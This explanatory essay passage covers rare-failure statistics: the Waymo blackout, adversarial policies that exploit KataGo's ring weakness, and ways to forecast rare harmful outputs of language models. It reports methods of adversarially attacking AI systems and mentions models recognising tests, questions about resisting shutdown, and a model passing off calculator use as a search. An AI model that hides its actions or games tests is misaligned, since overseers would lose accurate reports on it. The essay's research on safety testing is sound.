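Suppose a robotaxi company sorts 1,000 requests for help by cause. Double-parked vehicles caused 600, roadworks 300, emergency vehicles 80 and broken traffic lights 12. The other eight each have a cause that appears only once, such as a fallen tree, a film crew or a loose horse. The Good–Turing estimate is 8/1,000, so the next request has about a 0.8% chance of having a cause that is not on the list.

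This works because the next request is in much the same position as a request removed from the record. If we remove each of the 1,000 requests in turn and compare it with the other 999, its cause is new eight times out of 1,000, once for each of the eight requests whose cause appears only once. The estimate doesn't show what the new cause will be or how much damage it will do.

### Why neither method covers a blackout

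Both methods assume independent observations, but all the cars in a city on a given day share the same power grid, weather and crowds. For a citywide failure, the number of days in the record matters more than the number of miles.

Suppose 800 cars each drive 125 miles a day in one city. Together they would cover 100 million miles in 1,000 days. If no citywide failure happened in that time, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3/1,000 a day on the chance of one, or about 1.1 failures a year. The record therefore could not rule out one citywide failure every year. If a major blackout happens once in ten years on average, there is a 76% chance that none would happen during those 1,000 days.

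Spreading the miles over more cities doesn't solve the problem. With only 100 cars in each city, 100 million miles would cover 8,000 days of driving, counting each city's days separately, but no local blackout would have affected enough cars to test the company's staffing. Older driving data also becomes less relevant as the software changes and fleets grow.

The Good–Turing estimate has a different weakness here. It relies on causes that appear exactly once, but a blackout that affects hundreds of cars produces many requests at once. Blackouts add nothing to N₁ before the first large one, and afterwards they look like a common cause that the company has seen hundreds of times. If the company counted days instead of requests, a single blackout day would count as a cause that appeared once. But 1,000 days is a small sample, and someone would first have to think of sorting days by what all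 the cars had in common.

Dark traffic signals were a familiar kind of input, and Waymo had a rule for them, so a detector of out-of-distribution inputs would probably not have flagged any single junction. The number of cars that needed help at once was unusual, but no car's own data would have shown it.

### Warnings before the outage

In its filing, Waymo called the circumstances "a novel challenge". Smith described them as unusual but foreseeable, and earlier recommendations and incidents support his view. He and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency planning covering overwhelmed remote assistants, lost communications and roads blocked by driverless cars. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee on transport also recommended planning for emergencies. Before California approved commercial robotaxis in August 2023, San Francisco's fire and transport officials had reported dozens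 of cases in which robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic.

The hotline had also failed before. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers made five calls and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response from Waymo, according to the city's filing. Again, Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. The blackout was therefore a grey swan for Waymo and even less of a surprise for the city's dispatchers.

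Waymo knew how many cars it had in the city and how often they asked for confirmation at dark signals. From these it could have roughly estimated how many requests a large blackout would produce and compared the result with the number its operators could answer. It could have done this without knowing the probability of a blackout or the date of the substation fire, which nobody could have predicted.

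Waymo also had usable warnings on the day itself. Traffic lights had been dark for about five hours before the requests surged, and Waymo's own facilities had lost power by 3 pm. Koopman thinks the company should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

The damage was limited mainly because the cars stopped in uncertain situations instead of driving on. Most eventually moved by themselves. Waymo's crews, tow trucks and the city's first responders moved the rest, and this work took firefighters away from their normal duties during the blackout.

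### Fixes, fireworks and floods

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals to address this failure. It had also added a way to mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

The alert is a form of change detection, and it should work quickly. The formula ln(G)/D, which gave the delay for the sepsis alerts, applies here too. When a randomly varying number of requests rises from an average of a to an average of b per minute, each minute carries

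D = b × ln(b/a) − (b − a).

In the example above, requests rose from 46 to 66 a minute, so D is about 3.8. If the company accepts one false alarm in ten years, the delay is about four minutes, and only 24 requests are waiting by then. An alert that counts only requests about dark signals, which are normally rare, should be even faster. On 20 December, 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension.

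Marking the blackout region probably helps more, because it reduces the demand for operators in the first place. But it only applies to blackouts.

At a hearing on 2 March, Waymo's representatives apologised and described other improvements, including better staffing during major incidents. They could not say how many people they had added. The city's fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo's software to directly receive their messages about areas to avoid, but the company would not commit to that at the hearing. A state law gave operators of driverless cars until 1 July to make sure first responders calling their hotlines could reach a person within 30 seconds.

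Three days after that deadline, a large crowd came to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the event's only parking area, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), and others blocked key streets after the show. Waymo blamed severe congestion and unplanned road closures. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that some of the cars idled until their batteries ran flat and crews had to tow them.

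Waymo was only one cause of the jam. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, points out that more people than expected had come to the city, many in their own cars. Counts of the affected robotaxis vary. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, reports around a dozen, fewer than KQED counted in the parking area alone.

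The gridlock was another common-cause failure, although the published accounts do not mention a shortage of remote operators. Cars stuck in the same jam ran down their batteries over the same few hours, and each one that ran flat made the jam harder to clear. An alert about dark traffic signals would not have helped. The city drew a narrower lesson. Barmann (2026) reported in *Tuesday Morning Topline* that it banned Waymo pickups and drop-offs near parts of the waterfront during Fleet Week in October.

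Waymo had more warning than in the blackout when heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026. It tracked the storm for hours and scaled back its operations before stopping them at about 11 am, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026), an unsigned local report. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in The Machine Record's register of robot incidents, which is based on press reports, gives the same sequence.

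Cars still got stuck. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes one that stopped at about 10:20 am in front of water spouting from a manhole, blocking one of the street's few passable lanes. Elsewhere, a passenger posted that he had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half, that it had pulled over more than ten times, and that he could no longer reach customer support. He guessed that too many people were calling at once. His guess is weak evidence, but if he was right, a shared service had again run out of capacity.

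Cutting the fleet reduces the total demand for help, but it doesn't make the remaining cars better at dealing with water, and a single car can block a lane. In the December 2025 blackout, most cars could handle the junctions, but the help they shared ran short. In the flood, at least some cars seem to have been unable to handle the road itself. Waymo already knew about this kind of failure, because it had issued a software recall earlier in 2026 after one of its cars encountered a flooded road in San Antonio.

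When the next storm approached, Waymo had clearly learned to take its cars off the road earlier. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company paused its entire Bay Area service from 4 am on Monday 23 November, having announced the decision the day before. Pausing early means offering no rides, and it works for storms because forecasters can predict them.

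It is harder to tell whether Waymo has fixed the shortage of remote help. Its fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 cars by August (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*). If it still had 70 operators, each would be responsible for 57 cars instead of 43. Waymo told the March hearing that it can add operators when demand rises, but an hour's delay in adding them would have been too long on 20 December. The city has asked regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them in exercises with local agencies.

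Koopman asked what would have happened if the blackout had been an earthquake. Nobody could have recalled the cars the day before, and signals, roads and mobile networks might all have failed at once. Smith notes that without wireless communications, the cars could not have received remote help. In that case, Waymo could have marked the blackout region on its own map but might have had no way to send that update to the cars.

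## Superhuman Go programs beaten by a simple strategy

Conditions changed for the AI systems in the pandemic, the 2021 housing market and the San Francisco blackout. In Go, the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. Yet in 2022, researchers trained a program that loses to most amateurs but wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human.

### The game and the program

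In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them. The game has about 10^172 possible positions, far too many to compute perfect play.

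KataGo learned only from games against itself, as its developer explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019). Given a position, its neural network estimates the chance of winning and assigns a probability to each possible next move. Before each move, a search uses these numbers to explore likely continuations. Each "visit" adds one position to the search, so more visits mean more looking ahead. After a batch of games, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities better match the search results and its estimates of winning better match the actual outcomes. The improved network then plays the next batch.

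KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors. An earlier version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. By 2022, KataGo had trained on about 57 million games. At 512 visits per move, its estimated rating was more than 600 points above that of the best human player, so it would be expected to win about 97% of their games.

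There were also theoretical grounds for confidence, because idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Professionals had trained with KataGo since 2019, apparently without finding a reliable way to beat it.

### Training an opponent against a fixed target

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo's network and trained a much smaller one to beat it. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Because the attacker began with random play, it first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

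The first flaw Wang and colleagues found was that KataGo, when playing without search, would pass while it was behind. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, so they trained an attacker to exploit this. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, even though its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5%. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost every game.

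The researchers repeated the procedure against the patched program and found a second flaw. The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo and less than 2% as many games.

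The attacker starts by placing a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game that an expert analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring at any point until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

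Apart from this trap, the attacker plays badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked as a beginner over more than 2,300 games on a public server. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. A single rating can't represent this circle, so KataGo's rating didn't reveal the weakness.

Wu suspects that the network evaluates a group by passing information from stone to stone, and that on a ring it fails to detect when the information has come full circle. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring mattered by changing one or two stones to break it, without changing who was winning or the best next move. KataGo's evaluation changed greatly. This suggests that the ring causes the error, though it doesn't show that double counting is the reason.

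The same attacker, with no further training, won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a beginner should win almost none, and the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponents' replies.

A machine found the attack, but another of the researchers, an expert player, studied the game records and learned to carry it out without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

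### A failure within unchanged rules

KataGo used the same network and played under the same rules in the games it won and the games it lost. The attacker changed only which positions came up, so this was a deliberate covariate shift in a stationary environment.

Self-play rarely reached these positions because both sides used the same network. If that network overrates the safety of rings, neither side has a reason to attack one. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) also notes that self-play from the opening position can train a network poorly on important positions later in the game. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), KataGo already starts some games from altered positions taken from past games, but that was evidently not enough to prevent this weakness.

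Suppose that none of KataGo's 57 million training games had contained the trap. By the rule of three, a tester could then be 95% confident that the trap occurs in fewer than one in 19 million games of self-play. That bound would be correct for self-play, but it would not apply to games against the attacker, 97% of which KataGo lost, because the rule assumes that future games come from the same source as past ones.

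### Why deliberate search finds what random testing misses

Wang and colleagues also tried opponents with simple fixed rules, such as playing random moves, staying near the edge or mirroring KataGo's moves. None worked well once KataGo used at least four visits. But an older version without search lost every game to random moves, and the rule against early passing fixed this. Random play could therefore have revealed the passing flaw, though it did not reveal the ring.

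Learning helps an attacker find traps that random play would almost never complete. If a trap requires 20 particular choices, and a random player makes each one time in ten, random play would complete it once in 10^20 games. An attacker that can tell after each correct choice that it has made progress needs about ten attempts per choice, or 200 in total.

The attacker improved in roughly distinct stages. After 220 million training steps, it was capturing large groups of various shapes, but only when KataGo used no search. From about 270 million steps, it mostly built rings. At around 500 million, it began to set traps far enough ahead to beat KataGo even when KataGo used search. The attacker could learn even from games it lost, because its network also learned to predict who would own each point on the board.

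### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its assessment from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can directly compare distant points.

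| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost, relative to the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
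| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The original attack costs 10% here instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's own training took more computing.)

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids it. After Wu added positions from this attack and the latest ring attack to the training games, the gift attacker's win rate fell from 91% to zero and the ring attacker's fell from 65% to 3%. A newly trained ring attacker still won 75% of its games.

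The computing figures in the table include the training of any earlier attacker that a new one started from. Someone who already had the earlier attacker needed only 293 more days on one graphics processor to beat the May 2024 version, or 0.7% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. The transformer's figure is as high as 467% mostly because that program had received little training, rather than because the defence worked. Adapting the original attacker to beat it took less computing than training the transformer had.

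Over the nine rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games, but producing the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. The defended program also lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo, so the training had probably weakened its ordinary play.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks do not cause the flaw, and suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) complicates this. Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million human games and had them play the original attacker from 24 positions that already contained rings. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games, although it had not learned from self-play. The other network, which mixed convolutional and transformer layers, lost only 24%.

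So neither convolution nor self-play seems necessary for the flaw. The rarity of rings in both human games and self-play could explain part of the flaw, but not all of it, because KataGo trained on many rings and still failed on slightly different ones. The mixed network gave the most encouraging result, but Ju and colleagues tested it only against the old attacker, and the other three defences had also passed or nearly passed that test.

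Two papers from 2025 extend these findings. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which includes experiments on the video game StarCraft II, also found that simple retraining was a poor defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* presents a faster way to find situations in which a program fails, without training an attacker. Finding attacks more easily could help defenders, since this took more resources than any other part of the nine rounds.

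### What a failed search leaves open

Game theorists measure a player's worst weakness by its exploitability. For a program π,

exploitability = max W(q, π) − v,

where W(q, π) is the share of games that an opponent q wins against π, the maximum runs over all possible opponents, and v is the share that perfect players would each win against the other. If the players draw colours at random, v is 50%. The attacker's 97.3% therefore proves that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 47.3 percentage points.

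Attacks can give only lower bounds of this kind, because a better attacker may exist even when one fails. For example, against the program defended over nine rounds, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and further training no longer helped. Anyone who had tried only that attacker might have concluded that the program was nearly safe, but the last attacker of the series won 59% at the same setting.

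Certified robustness offers a real upper bound, but only for a stated set of changes. One method, randomised smoothing, works for image classifiers. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, repeats this for many copies of the image, and returns the most common label. Suppose that a share p of the noisy copies receive the label "cat". If someone alters the original image by a distance d, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, then the share labelled "cat" is at least

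Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is again the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This share stays above one half, so the label cannot change, as long as

d < σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the limit is 1.16. The guarantee covers every alteration within that distance, including those nobody has thought of. In practice, p is estimated from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

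The guaranteed distance of 1.16 is small, however. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white changes its three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or 1.73, which is already outside the guarantee. If the change is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can change by only 0.003, less than one step on the usual 256-step scale. The certificate also shows only that the label stays the same within this distance, not that it is correct.

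Go has no obvious equivalent of a small change to an image. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a single stone can decide a game. The attacker also plays legal moves for a hundred turns or more, until the board resembles little that KataGo has trained on, rather than making small changes to a familiar position. Tseng and colleagues instead ask whether an ordinary player could avoid the program's mistakes, how much computing an attacker needs, and how quickly extra search helps. Even the figure for computing is only an upper limit, since someone may find an attack that needs less.

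### What people knew, and what KataGo's estimates showed

Researchers had described this kind of failure beforehand. In 2020, a group that included some of the same people beat simulated robots with opponents that behaved strangely instead of playing well. Go programmers also knew of several specific weaknesses, and Wu had patched some of them in KataGo. But Wang and colleagues did not know about the ring until their attacker used it. For them, this weakness was a grey swan they had gone looking for, but it was probably a black swan for players who trusted KataGo's assessments.

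Nobody could have given the failure a single probability, because its likelihood depends on the opponent. KataGo's own estimates were falsely reassuring. The attacker's moves were odd from the start but looked like poor play, and in the analysed game KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. Zillow's managers faced a similar problem when a rise in accepted offers looked like progress.

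More search helped somewhat. Of 10 decisive positions where KataGo had chosen losing moves at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight at 500,000 visits. But those positions came from games against an earlier attacker. In five positions from games that the final attacker won against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

The damage was small mainly because these were games. Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training soon after the attack became public. It helped that anyone could run KataGo and that the researchers published what they found. Access to KataGo would also have let someone develop the attack in secret and use it on other companies' programs, including ones they could not inspect.

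## Forecasting rare language model outputs before release

Companies that release language models, the programs behind chatbots, have to worry about failures that turn up by chance as well as those that attackers search for, as in the Go experiments. They can test a model on only a tiny fraction of the queries it will receive, so they can miss rare failures. If a model produces a certain harmful output once in 10 million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, but the output should appear about ten times in 100 million queries after release. A test that finds no failures is weak evidence that failures are rare. By the rule of three, 1,000 queries without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 300,000 failures in those 100 million.

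### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same query can therefore get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 harmful requests, written without tricks to get around refusals, on five small models trained to refuse such requests. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer, first from a single answer produced by always choosing the most probable token, and then from 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

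| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and at this scale even rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of the requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer. The judge was probably more accurate than that, since Olmo's figure was only 17.9%, but false alarms could still account for much of the lowest figures.

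### Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to forecast failures that no test has produced. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Their method comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate a 500-year flood from a much shorter record. Its central theorem concerns the largest value in a big sample of independent observations. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three shapes. One is for quantities with a fixed upper limit, one is for power-law tails, and the third, the Gumbel distribution, is for tails that thin out roughly exponentially. Jones and colleagues assume a Gumbel shape and proceed as follows:

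1. For each test query, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Fit the straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b to the ten highest scores. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
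4. Extend the line. One query in n exceeds the score at which ln(1/n) = aψ + b, so

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

5. Convert the result back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

(The paper's own version of the formula in step 4 has the wrong sign in front of b.) The line in step 3 is straight because a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β has

S(ψ) = 1 − e^(−e^(−(ψ−μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ−μ)/β)

for large ψ, and the logarithm of the right-hand side is −ψ/β + μ/β.

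In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a p of at least 10^−8 and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^−6. The exponent has gone from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75, and in the forecast it is multiplied by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Forecast chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one |
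|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 27 |

The riskiest query is only part of the danger. If a model answers n queries once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which is 63% for a million queries with a p of one in a million each.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For chlorine gas, they had a language model write 100,000 queries meant to elicit instructions for making it, and removed any that already contained the key ingredient. They then calculated the probability that a Claude model would answer each query with one fixed sentence containing the instructions. A single run of the model gives this probability, but estimating it from sampled answers could take millions of runs.

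They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be, and the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 queries. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the factor by which a typical forecast was off.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme value method | Bell curve |
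|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the settings, the figure was 72%. The typical error was a factor of 47, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by a factor in the thousands on average. Most of the errors overestimated the risk, though. The extreme value method underestimated the risk of the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

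The method did better on multiple-choice questions about behavior such as resisting shutdown. Jones and colleagues varied the standing instructions that tell the model what kind of assistant to be, and forecast its highest probability of choosing the bad option. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method.

Jones and colleagues had to measure the true answer to check their forecasts, so none of the forecasts extrapolated beyond about 1,000 times the size of the test. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to 100 million would mean extrapolating by a factor of 100,000, about 100 times further than they checked.

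### Making failures more common in the test

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by making the failure more common in testing and then correcting for the change. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a query contains three particular words, each of which independently appears in one query in 100. Random testing would find this failure once in a million queries. A tester could instead include each word in half the queries, independently, so that one query in eight causes the failure. Each failing query is (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 millionths, as common in ordinary use as in the test, so the tester counts it as 8 millionths of a failure. The estimated failure rate is then 1/8 × 8 millionths, which is the correct one in a million.

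*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) compared this approach with extrapolation from a model's internal activations. It tested both on three small language models, with one, two and four layers, by estimating how often random text of various kinds would make a model choose a particular next token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Measuring them took 4.3 billion runs for each model and kind of text, while each method was limited to 65,536 runs.

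For importance sampling, Wu and Hilton calculated which input tokens made the target output more likely and sampled those tokens more often. For the other approach, they recorded the list of numbers inside the model just before it produced each output. They split each list into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real lists into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Their estimate was the share of artificial lists that would produce the target output.

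To score an estimate q of a true probability p, they used

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so false reassurance costs more than a false alarm. Importance sampling did best at all three model sizes. Recombining activations came next, and simply fitting a bell curve to the model's outputs was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

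But importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output, but treating the function as random gives that output a probability of about 1 in 2^256. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no failing input for the rarest targets and so returns zero. Recombining activations tends to overestimate the probability, because uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. The paper instead proposes a staged estimate, which multiplies the chances of passing a series of easier thresholds, so that six steps with a one in ten chance each give an estimate of one in a million.

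Wu and Hilton's tests covered single tokens, and a developer could block a dangerous one. Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. They altered a model's activations to create an unsafe copy, sampled answers from the copy, and weighted each one by how much more or less likely the original was to write it. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

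An unsafe copy can also fail in different ways from the original. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a LessWrong post, describes estimating how often a model produces rare failures by blending it with an altered version and extrapolating. A commenter objected that if the original's rare insult is "buffoon" but the altered version usually writes "numbskull", the extrapolation will be based on the wrong word. Importance sampling has the same problem when the copy almost never produces the original's typical failures.

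### When the tail changes shape

The straight line that Jones and colleagues fit is only an approximation, and its error depends on the shape of the score distribution's tail. Suppose a tester draws a line through the scores that one query in 100 and one in 1,000 exceed, then extends it to one in 100,000. If the scores follow a bell curve, the line gives 4.6 standard deviations, while the true value is 4.3. If they follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the line gives about 12 standard deviations, while the true value is about 28.

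Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

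Jones and colleagues had more often erred in the other direction. The difference may come from their queries, since a model wrote all the queries about a given substance from the same instructions, while real users write many kinds of prompt. If a rare and risky kind is missing from the test, the highest scores come only from the common kinds, and a line fitted to them can't predict the rare one. Schwarzer and Niekum reproduced this problem with a model that had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one.

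The proposed remedy is to retrain the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. But training on forecast accuracy alone can make the worst leaks more likely. In a version without a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The retraining also needs examples of the risky prompts, so it can't help with a kind of prompt that nobody has collected.

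### New users and adversaries

Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source. Suppose a new kind of user appears after release and sends one in every 100,000 queries, and the model gives a harmful answer to 10% of them. Among 100 million queries, 1,000 would come from these users, and about 100 of those would get a harmful answer. The forecast in the earlier example put the chance of a harmful answer below 4% for even the riskiest of 100 million queries. A test of 1,000 queries from the new mix would have only about a 1% chance of including any from these users, and a test on older queries would include none.

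Checking that the two sets of queries look alike does not suffice. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, with enough queries, two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have an arbitrarily large gap between their worst cases.

An adversary breaks the assumption more thoroughly by choosing queries deliberately. Someone who finds a query with a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of getting at least one by sending it 1,000 times. They can also change the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, with no attempt at trickery. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer went from less than one in a million to 19%. An attacker can also keep the most effective wording and improve on it, as the Go attacker did by learning from partial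 successes. The attacker may therefore get further in a few thousand attempts than ordinary users would in billions.

Angell and colleagues report accurate worst-case forecasts for queries they had not used to make the forecasts. But they split the reworded requests at random, using 30% to make the forecasts and 70% to check them, so almost every request had versions in both sets and the test did not include a new kind of query.

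### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to get realistic test queries is to reuse real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, does this. OpenAI takes recent conversations with its current model, deletes the model's last reply from each, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. That rate is the forecast, which OpenAI compares with what happens after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

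Realistic queries also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and change its behaviour in response. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts beat the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model only for behaviours whose rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of that error came from differences between the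 simulation and the live system. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

OpenAI says that replaying conversations has informed its safety measures and release decisions, but does not name a particular decision. It does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Methods that cover rarer failures have no reported role in release decisions. Anthropic's summary of the extreme value method, for example, does not mention its use in safety measures or release decisions.

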